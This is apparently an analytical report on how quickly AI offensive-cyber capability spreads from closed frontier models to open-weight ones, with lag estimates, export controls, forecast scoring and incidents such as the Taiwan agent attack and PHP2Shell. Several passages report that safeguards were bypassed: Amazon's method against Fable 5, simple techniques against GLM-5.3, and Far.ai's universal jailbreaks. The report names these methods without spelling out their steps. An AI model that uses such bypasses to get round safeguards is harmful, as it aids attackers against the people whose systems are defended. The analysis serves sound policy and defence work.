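Falling costs spread advanced AI capabilities beyond developers to ordinary users. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. The largest open-weight models are far too large for such a card, so most people who want to use one still have to rent a server or pay a hosting company. As similar ability fits into smaller models, attackers will depend less on companies that could notice what they are doing.

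Theft would be the fastest way to catch up. Someone who copied a closed model's weights would have its full ability at once, without its filters or monitoring. The known open-weight models can be explained without theft, since each trails the frontier and has its own strengths and weaknesses. But the further ahead a restricted model is, the more its weights are worth to a thief.

### Computing power

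Followers lack computing power more than any other resource. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months.

A rough calculation turns that ratio into time. If total capacity in both countries also doubles every nine months, China has today what the United States had

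9 × log₂(72 / 10) ≈ 26 months

ago. Yet open-weight models, most of the best of which are Chinese, have trailed by about four to seven months on most measures. Chinese developers must therefore make up most of the shortfall in other ways.

Followers can use chips in other countries, which Epoch AI's figures don't credit to them because the figures count computers by location, not by user. The United States' share of computing power also supports many competing developers and a huge number of customers, so no single company can put all of it into one training run. Followers also spend less on ideas that turn out not to work.

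A large difference in computing power need not make the lag grow. As long as both sides' computing power grows at the same steady rate, the ratio stays at seven to one and the implied lag stays at 26 months. The lag gets longer if China's share falls, or if growth slows, because a sevenfold increase then takes more time.

scaling01 expects the American lead to last. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the trend lines for American and Chinese models did not meet in July, and Anthropic's scores were rising by about 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. scaling01 argues that American developers were holding back much larger models, which rumour put at around 10 trillion parameters, and that Kimi K3 had only caught up with the previous generation. But OpenAI's scores were also rising by only 14 points a year, more slowly than Z.ai's. What scaling01 found was a fast-moving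 Anthropic more than a general American acceleration.

Cloutier and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from catch-up times, which fell while American companies kept their advantage in computing. Interconnects describes the same fact as puzzling and suggests that Z.ai uses its computers far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. So far the evidence favours this side, since AISI found in December that the lag in hacking had stayed about the same. Even so, followers might have been closer still if they had had more chips.

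More computing power also lets a country run more copies of a model, and run them faster, an advantage that measures of lag leave out. This helps a defender searching millions of files more than an attacker who needs one working exploit.

A new American rule may tighten this constraint. Since 19 November, Chinese companies have needed a licence to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. In July, Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

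People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become twelve months or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Going from six months to twelve would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six. The rule could therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Other developers' releases would fill some of the gap.

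The same article says that the rule could push GLM-5.5 from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November, however, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which uses an existing model of 750 billion parameters and, according to Z.ai, performs like models three to four times as large. A delay to one large model therefore may not hold up everyone who wants a better open-weight model for as long.

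### Release decisions

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. How much this delayed the model's spread depends on when Z.ai would otherwise have published the weights. It had published GLM-5.2's weights three days after launch, so the wait for GLM-5.3 was about eleven days longer. Moonshot took eleven days to publish Kimi K3's weights, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that they arrived as promised. Z.ai's wait was only about three days longer than Moonshot's.

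Two weeks can help defenders who are ready to use them, for instance by letting them run the model on their own code first. Most fixes would not reach users in that time, since even Firefox's had typically taken longer to ship. Interconnects argued that such precautions hardly matter once a developer intends to publish the weights, because if that developer doesn't, another company will soon publish a similar model.

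Moonshot's removal of security data went further, because it changed the model for everyone. The company said it did not want open-weight models to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's result roughly fits that claim, because Mythos 5 was four and a half months old when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it. If every open-weight developer followed the same principle, and closed developers kept improving, new hacking abilities would take at least three months to spread from public closed models to downloadable ones. But the principle is voluntary, and Moonshot used an internal benchmark to apply it.

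The removal lowered the score on that benchmark by 9.5 percentage points. GLM-5.3 gained 30 points on ExploitBench in about two months of further development, so the loss looks equivalent to a few weeks of progress. The delay could be longer, because the tests differ and points near the top of the scale may be harder to gain. An attacker with enough computers could also put security tasks back into the training. Moonshot's choice probably delayed the spread of exploit-building by weeks, or perhaps a few months.

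The lag also depends on how long closed developers wait to release their models. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and considers this probably the largest reason why Chinese models look so close. The followers keep training their models while American companies test theirs. Cloutier and colleagues agree that these delays exist but say they aren't new. GPT-4 came out 218 days after its training ended. If Mythos's training ended in mid-February, 114 days passed before the launch of Fable 5. Longer testing by the leaders therefore can't explain why catch-up times have fallen since GPT-4.

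Restricting Mythos Preview may have slowed distillation, since other developers could not query it. Z.ai still published a model with similar exploit-building ability about 143 days later. Without the restriction, attackers could have bought the same ability in April. The restriction mainly delayed access to Anthropic's own model, and probably had less effect, if any, on other developers' progress.

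### The export-control directive of June 2026

The American government also tried to control access directly. On the evening of 12 June it ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

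| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government issues the directive and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general sale |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |

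The directive followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around the safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, wrote that Amazon's findings had reportedly made the White House worry about China's access to the model. Anthropic said the method had only led Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration.

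If Anthropic's tests were right, a determined foreign user could already download everything the directive withheld, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

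The suspension kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, so a developer that depended on copying its answers might have lost up to that much time. There is no sign that anyone did. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights four days after the directive, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 fifteen days after Fable 5 returned. The directive did not affect their computers, training tasks or the models they had already downloaded.

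Defenders also lost time. American organisations had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating the return of access for its foreign partners. Defenders could keep searching for flaws with older Anthropic models, which the directive did not cover. But the directive shortened their head start with the newest model by at least two weeks, while delaying developers who wanted to copy it by at most 19 days.

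## What was forecast, and how the forecasts have fared

Anthropic's April warning was the first of several published forecasts about how soon Mythos-like hacking ability would spread. AI companies and government agencies made others between June and December 2026. None included a numerical probability and few included a date, so how accurate they seem depends heavily on how one reads the wording.

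### The forecasts

In April Anthropic based its forecast only on "the rate of AI progress", without naming a date, a likely follower or a test. It also predicted in the same announcement that frontier models would probably advance substantially over the next few months, while defending the world's computer systems might take years.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have Mythos-class models "within 6 to 12 months". It warns that they could release these models without safeguards against misuse, which could make cyberattacks much more frequent and less predictable. The only reason it gives for the forecast is that Mythos Preview continued a long-term trend. It doesn't define "many" or explain what a model must do to count as Mythos-class.

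Government bodies made vaguer forecasts that month. AISI thought open-weight models could soon match the hacking abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. In July AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured, 4 to 7 months, did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump of April. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said in a joint statement, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement named no AI company, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

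On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, which would become cheaper and open to more people (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The signatories expected a growing number of increasingly complicated attacks by AI models "in the months ahead" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

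In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the headline of its *Cyber chief* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, describes such attacks as likely by 2028. On 1 December, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC published another forecast in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As Martin quotes it, the capabilities of today's closed frontier models are "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that this forecast is based on open-weight models trailing closed ones by four to six months.

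Here is a fair test for each forecast.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | What would count as right | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Others match Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws | None |
| 2 June | Anthropic | Many other companies have Mythos-class models | 2 June 2027 |
| Early June | AISI | An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at hacking | None |
| June | Five Eyes | Attackers use AI against advanced systems | "Months" |
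| 27 August | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | AI models carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones | "Months" |
| November | NCSC | Attackers use AI against British critical infrastructure | 2028 |
| 1 December | NCSC | An open-weight model matches the closed models of December 2026 | 31 December 2027 |

### How long "not long" turned out to be

Anthropic warned that it would not take long for the ability to spread, but gave no deadline. The warning can be compared with the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured for open-weight models in 2025. Counting from 7 April 2026, that lag predicts an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between 7 October 2026 and 7 February 2027. If the ability spread sooner than that, Anthropic's warning was right.

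OpenAI was the first to come close. It released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the announcement, and the model scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. According to Developments Today's summary of an Ars Technica report, GPT-5.5 also solved one hard reverse-engineering task in under 11 minutes for $1.73. Mythos Preview remained better at building exploits until July, three to four months after the announcement, when GPT-5.6 Sol overtook it on ExploitBench.

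The evidence on whether open-weight models had caught up changed within a few weeks in summer. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published results showing that Kimi K3 was still far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, which suggested that the ability had not yet spread to downloadable models. About five weeks later, Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview. The planned release date was 143 days after the April announcement and 40 days before the earliest date that the 2025 lag implied.

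The evidence about attackers is thinner. In July, Lawfare judged that open-weight models were speeding up the work of expert hackers but could not run whole campaigns by themselves. It also described a single hacker who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models that predate Mythos Preview, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The case shows that an attacker can do serious damage with weaker models despite a developer's safeguards, but not that Mythos-class ability has spread.

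Anthropic's April forecast was right about other developers and about downloadable models. It is still unclear whether attackers have used a Mythos-class model against real targets. The companion forecast, that the frontier would advance substantially within months, has also come true. The Astra models reliably finished a range that Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, could not.

AISI's early-June forecast did well too. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the institute's newer ranges. In July, AISI had left open whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump. They did so in about seven months, at least for attacks on simulated networks.

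### How many is "many"?

The June forecast is harder to score. If "within 6 to 12 months" gives both an earliest and a latest date, its window opened on 2 December 2026 and closes on 2 June 2027, roughly 8 to 14 months after Mythos Preview was announced. That lag is longer than those AISI measured, but AISI measured how soon the best follower catches up, and it should take longer for many to catch up.

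Much depends on what "Mythos-class" means, because Anthropic's models in that tier have improved since April and differ greatly in hacking ability. The table lists the other companies known to have met each of four possible standards by 9 December.

| Possible standard | Companies |
|---|---|
| General ability of Fable 5 | OpenAI, Moonshot, Amazon |
| Mythos 5's ability to attack simulated networks | OpenAI, Moonshot |
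| Roughly Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits | OpenAI, Z.ai |
| Hacking ability of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest | Possibly OpenAI |

Amazon is on the list because its open-weight model Ergo reached Fable 5's level on the Progress Index, which measures general ability and is a weak indicator of hacking ability. Moonshot is missing from the third row because AISI did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploit development. Some companies may also have suitable unreleased models, which would count because Anthropic wrote "have" rather than "release".

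Four companies have met at least one of the first three standards, but only OpenAI is known to have met all three. The forecast has already come true if three companies count as "many" and general ability is enough, but requiring five companies with proven hacking ability is closer to the ordinary meaning of "many" and to the subject of the announcement. On that stricter reading, it hasn't come true yet, but Anthropic has until June to be right, so the forecast is best treated as undecided.

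In one sense, Anthropic's forecast came true early. Since 4 November, any company has been able to download, change and run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so thousands of companies could be said to "have" such a model. Anthropic presumably meant companies that could build one, but the difference is small for a defender, because an attacker can use a model without knowing how to train it.

Anthropic wrote only that other companies *could* release such models without safeguards, which hardly any event could have proved wrong. The stronger claim, that someone *would* do so, also turned out to be true. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's attack tasks, and simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Z.ai's planned release date was 87 days after the June forecast, and Moonshot published its weights 155 days after it, so both came before the forecast window opened. If Anthropic meant six months as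 the earliest date for the first such release, its forecast was too late.

### The forecast for 2027

The deadline for the NCSC's forecast about open-weight models is the end of 2027. A reasonable test is whether someone has by then published the weights of a model that can finish Zero Energy as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. With the NCSC's lag of four to six months, others would catch up between mid-March and mid-May 2027. The forecast covers all of 2027, so it would be right for any lag between about one and a half and thirteen and a half months. That range includes ten months, the longest lag in AISI's 2025 measurements.

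In formal assessments, the NCSC uses "likely" to mean a probability of roughly 55% to 75%, following a scale used across British intelligence. Its December forecast appeared in a blog post, where the word may be less exact. If the scale applies, the NCSC allowed at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong, which seems cautious for so wide a window. Some caution is sensible, because no open-weight model has yet finished Zero Energy and a few companies could settle the outcome by choosing whether to publish their weights.

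The forecast for critical infrastructure will be harder to judge. Investigators would have to establish that attackers used AI and that the AI mattered to the attack, and either finding might not become public.

### The day the lag was supposed to reach zero

The NCSC assumed that the lag would stay about the same. In mid-2026 a popular chart suggested that it would soon vanish. The chart plotted open-weight models' lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and that lag had been falling since the summer of 2024. Doubleword extended a straight line through the data, which reached zero around 3 December 2026, and joked about the result in the post.

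The calculation behind such a prediction is short. If the lag is L₀ months now and shrinks by b months every month, then after t months it is

L(t) = L₀ − bt

and it reaches zero after L₀ / b months.

Two of yaroslavvb's measurements on the same index show how this works. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It fell by 6.4 months in 17.7 months, so b is about 0.36. At that rate, the remaining 3.4 months would disappear in another 9.4 months, in late March 2027.

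If the line instead starts 25 days later, with DeepSeek-R1 and its lag of 4.3 months on a related index, the lag falls by only 0.9 months in nearly 17 months. The line then reaches zero in late 2031, more than four years later than with the original starting point.

The lag was forecast to be zero on 3 December. That day, Raschka published a measurement that put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days behind on the Progress Index. The chart used the Intelligence Index instead, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Opus 5.5 was already available on 6 October, so if no other open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, the forecast was wrong on that index too, by at least 58 days.

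Assuming no change in the lag would have been more accurate. GLM-5.2's lag in June was 3.4 months, or about 103 days, only ten more than Raschka's figure in December. The closeness is partly luck, since the two figures come from different indices and GLM-5.2's was measured at release.

The straight line also doesn't reflect what a lag of zero would require. An open-weight developer would have to beat every closed model or match a new one on the day it came out. On 3 December the best closed model, Fable 5.2, was 24 days old, so an open-weight model that exactly matched it would still have been 24 days behind.

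Extending the straight line through DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2 a year past the point where the lag reaches zero would put open-weight models more than four months ahead of closed ones. That could happen, but the past trend gives little reason to expect it, because followers have less to learn from the leader as they get closer.

Doubleword knew the prediction was weak, because its own average over 18 measures had stayed almost flat. The index in the popular chart was one of the few measures on which open-weight models were catching up quickly, which is probably why the chart was popular.

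### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic had faced the same problem in April, but these flaws are much harder to fix because they are in the underlying mathematics, and correcting a few lines of code will not remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

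The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These use different mathematics, and the weaknesses don't affect the US government's published standards for them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had called for a faster move on 2 December. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

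They explained the hurry with another forecast that these capabilities would spread: "AI is advancing quickly, and American labs are not the only research labs." Like the April forecast, it has no date. It will also be harder to check, because a government or criminal group that found the same weaknesses would have strong reasons not to disclose them.

According to the statement, two companies independently found weaknesses of this kind within a few months, so the ability was not confined to one developer. But the companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders can't work out how far apart the two discoveries were.

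If other developers' open-weight models gained this ability four to seven months after the statement, they would have it between April and July 2027, around when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their move. Organisations that keep to a schedule of several years would be exposed for much longer. The estimate is very rough, because the lag of four to seven months comes from hacking tests, not mathematical research, and is measured from a closed model's release, and these models have not been released.

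The case also raised the question of whether to slow the research. According to Martin, there were reports that the NSA was pressing AI companies to curb such work. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues against that in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She distinguishes between discovering a weakness and disclosing it. She welcomes coordination with governments over disclosure, particularly when defenders need time, but thinks slowing the research would be a mistake because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories.

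She also argues that people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. If honest researchers stop trying, the weaknesses remain, and defenders are less likely to hear about them first.

How convincing this is depends on how far others lag behind the leaders. If they are a few months behind, a pause prevents little and gives up most of the defenders' warning. If they are many years behind, the leaders may be creating a danger that would not otherwise exist for a long time, since someone could steal or leak their findings. News that a weakness exists also helps others, because they then know that a search is worthwhile. Followers have caught up quickly in hacking, which makes Goldwasser's argument the stronger one for now, but nobody has measured the lag for this kind of research.

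Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in defence of their own testing. Three days after the joint statement, however, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. The block makes it harder for attackers to find the same weaknesses, but it also keeps outside cryptographers from using Claude for the scrutiny she wants more of.

### Who gains from the warnings

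Several of these forecasts come from companies that profit if people believe them. A warning that dangerous models will soon be everywhere promotes any company that already has one and creates demand for defences against them. Anthropic sells both access to such a model and a defensive product. In April it set a price for Glasswing partners who had used up their free credits for Mythos Preview, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The June forecast appeared in an announcement that also promoted Claude Security, a product that searches customers' code for flaws.

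Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised a competitor by calling restricted releases of this kind "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today. OpenAI later did something similar, announcing on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and had to convince investors that business was good while assuring governments that their models were safe.

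Anthropic's own timing gives sceptics some support. On 2 June it wrote that safeguards strong enough for a general release did not yet exist at Anthropic or, as far as it knew, anywhere else. A week later it put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5's filters may have been nearly ready on 2 June, but the announcement would have led readers to expect a longer wait.

Anthropic also had a financial reason not to predict that many competitors would match its best model within a year. A company about to sell shares would rather tell investors that its lead will last, and the forecast implied that customers would soon have alternatives. A company that cared only about its share price might have stressed how dangerous Mythos Preview was without saying how soon others would match it.

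The better reply comes from tests by AISI, which doesn't sell AI models. It found GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview on several measures and concluded that the April jump probably came from general progress in reasoning, coding and working autonomously, not from "a breakthrough specific to one model". This supports Anthropic's forecast that rivals would match Mythos Preview, because other developers will soon reach an ability that comes from general progress. Critics used the same result to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated how special its model was, but if they are right, rivals were more likely to match it.

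These outside bodies are not entirely independent. The NCSC based its forecast for 2027 on AISI's measurements of the lag, and AISI then cited that forecast when it published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the agreement between the two rests on one set of measurements. Epoch AI and CAISI made their own measurements and also found open-weight models several months behind.

Tests can't settle the forecasts about attacks in the same way. The August letter and the Five Eyes statement predicted what criminals and hostile governments would do, but a test on a simulated network with no defenders shows only what a model makes possible. The companies have an interest in alarming their customers, which is a good reason to wait for evidence from real incidents before accepting these forecasts.

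## What makes the forecasts uncertain

The simplest way to forecast when open-weight models will gain a hacking ability is to take the date a frontier model with that ability was announced and add the time open-weight models usually take to catch up. Anthropic announced its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. If open-weight models are still 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, as AISI estimated in July, someone will publish the weights of an equally capable model between March and June 2027. If the lag is instead 6 to 10 months, as AISI measured in 2025, this would happen between May and September 2027.

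Each row of the table changes one assumption behind this forecast. All rows except the second start from a lag of 4 to 7 months.

| Change | Open-weight model equals the frontier of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | March to June 2027 |
| The lag returns to its 2025 length | May to September 2027 |
| The November models are seven months ahead of trend, and followers only keep their usual pace | October 2027 to January 2028 |
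| Closed developers improve 1.4 times as fast as followers | Late April to early September 2027 |
| Closed developers improve twice as fast as followers | July 2027 to January 2028 |
| Tests understate what followers can do | Weeks to a few months earlier than March to June |
| Chinese developers stop publishing weights | Late June to late September 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, the year the NCSC named in its forecast. But if both the lag were ten months and leaders improved twice as fast as followers, an equally capable open-weight model would take 20 months and arrive in July 2028.

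### How steady the lag is

AISI's July estimate was based on only two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Later tests by several organisations added Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Suppose the shortest of these five lags was 4 months and the longest was 7, and that the next model's lag comes from the same distribution. Each of the six models is then equally likely to have the longest lag, so the next one has a one-in-six chance of taking more than 7 months, and the same chance of taking less than 4. That leaves only a two-in-three chance that its lag falls between 4 and 7 months. The true uncertainty is larger, because the five models come from three companies, which can learn from each other's published work.

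Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the general lag at about six months and predicts it will stay there because it has for several years. But individual models can vary a lot even when the average is steady. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, and a repeat of that lag would delay the forecast date to January 2028.

### Jumps and faster research

When a closed developer makes a sudden jump, a follower improving at its usual pace needs time to make up the jump on top of its usual lag. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend. At that pace, a follower that had been 4 to 7 months behind would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it, catching up between March and June 2027. But in less than five months, Z.ai came close to matching Mythos Preview at building exploits. Moonshot published a model that attacked simulated networks as well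 as Mythos 5 about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. Followers copied the April jump about as fast as they copy ordinary progress, which makes the table's third row look pessimistic.

The next jump may be harder to copy. In September, a software developer wrote on the blog jyn.dev that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The developer thought GLM models usually trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by 3 to 6 months, but expected a GLM model to take up to a year to match Astra.

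AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is an early test of this. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability on 1 September, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would finish the range between January and April 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all twelve attempts. If no open-weight model has succeeded by the end of April, open-weight developers will have taken longer to copy this jump than the last one.

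A lasting difference in speed would have a larger effect than a single jump. If the leader improves k times as fast as the follower and is L months ahead, the follower needs

k × L months

to reach the leader's present level. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and the corresponding factor for all developers together was 1.4. If followers had stayed at the old pace, k would be 2 or 1.4, as in the table.

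Both values look too high given past lags. When a leader is k times as fast as a follower, the follower's lag grows by 1 − 1/k months every month. That adds six months a year with k = 2 and about three and a half with k = 1.4. Anthropic's faster progress began around October 2025, but the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 and has stayed about the same since. Followers must have sped up too, perhaps by using AI in their own research, as Z.ai did when its agents built training tasks.

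Followers could fall further behind if the leaders keep more of their best models to themselves. A follower can't query a model that its rival uses only in-house, and the AI models it uses for its own research would be a generation behind. The first sign would probably be a lag that grows from one release to the next, though it would take several releases to rule out chance.

### What tests miss

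AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated what open-weight models can do. A determined attacker could spend months adapting one model to one kind of target. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox also depended on costly preparation.

The effect of extra effort on the lag is hard to estimate because the effort usually helps closed models too. It shortens the lag only if it helps open-weight models more. In AISI's tests, for instance, a larger token budget did not change which closed models the open-weight ones matched.

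Further training is one such effort, since anyone can retrain downloaded weights but nobody outside Anthropic can freely retrain Mythos 5.2. Moonshot's experiment with security data suggests that further training adds the equivalent of a few weeks of progress, or at most a few months. An attacker would need a lot of computing power and expertise to get that gain.

### Whether developers keep publishing weights

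The forecast also assumes that the companies with the best open-weight models will keep publishing them. Z.ai seemed willing in June, when its founder, Jie Tang, said it would probably have an open-source rival to Fable before the end of the year, according to Axios. Moonshot's principle is to stay at least three months behind public closed models in hacking ability. That would let it release a model equal to the newest of them from 9 February 2027, so the principle would not push back the forecast date.

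Leading American AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration every few months to ban open-weight models, according to a source close to the administration cited by Lawfare. Axios reported that the administration appeared in August to be considering rules for such models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing closed frontier models for hacking risk, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

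An American ban would probably not move the date much, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. jyn.dev argues that even a ban on hosting GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, in the United States and Europe would hardly help, since people would share the files elsewhere. A decision by the Chinese government would matter more, but so far President Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI.

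If all Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the forecast would depend on the best American one. On the Progress Index, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Adding the 111-day difference to the basic forecast gives the last row of the table. The index measures general ability, so American models could be further behind in hacking.

### Attacks with open-source tools

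Attackers may not use a downloadable model as soon as they get it, and the public may not hear about its use until much later. The evidence for this last step is a few incidents, some of them poorly documented.

Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its restrictions for hacking. But he thought that many of the AI-written attack programs seen so far were poor and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

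The first well-documented attack by AI agents on a government came in July. Over four days, the agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) attributes these figures to Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack. Experts suspected Chinese hackers, but neither Taiwan nor Dream confirmed where the attack came from.

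Accounts differ on how much the AI did by itself. The head of the Taiwan Network Information Center called the attack fully automated, while CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* uses a more cautious term in its title. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said hackers had combined conventional methods with AI agents such as OpenClaw. It also said the affected agencies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

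It is also unclear whether the hackers used an open-weight model. CyberScoop writes that they used open-source models, but CNN's report mentions open-source agents, which are programs that give a model instructions and tools and can run with a closed model. If the hackers did use an open-weight model, it was weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, since Z.ai didn't publish GLM-5.3's weights until after the attack. The case is good evidence that attackers can automate much of an intrusion, but weak evidence about Mythos-class models.

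Dream made the attack public on 12 August, at least twelve days after it ended. Other victims may never disclose an attack, or may not notice that AI played a part. So even if no attacks are reported for a month or two, some may have happened.

Attackers can also jailbreak closed models instead of waiting for open-weight models to match them. The Next Web reports that researchers at Far.ai discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A developer can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, but until then attackers can use the model.

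### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation released emergency patches for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Security researchers found the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's "PHP rushes out emergency patches..." (October 2026). Flaws in other widely used software, including the developer platform GitLab, also became public that week, and people began calling the month "Black October".

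Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. But *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any attempt succeed. The vice-president of the German cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to be much faster.

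One security startup said it had built a working exploit in less than a day, and by 26 October a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had made easy to attack. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports no widespread exploitation by that date. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts against the security company's sensors by 28 October, but only two confirmed successes, both from the same attacker. These counts don't give a success rate for real servers, because many of the attempts may have hit machines that were not vulnerable.

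The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a more serious attack, made public the same day, that Dream had observed on 25 October, four days after the patches. A suspected China-linked attacker took complete control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three of them belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, from which the attacker then extracted login credentials.

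The attack compromised only a small fraction of the firewalls that the attacker had looked at. Of about 19,000 firewalls, roughly 5,000 revealed their version. The attacker narrowed the list by country and version to 240 targets and compromised roughly one in ten of them, despite having built an exploit specifically for that kind of firewall.

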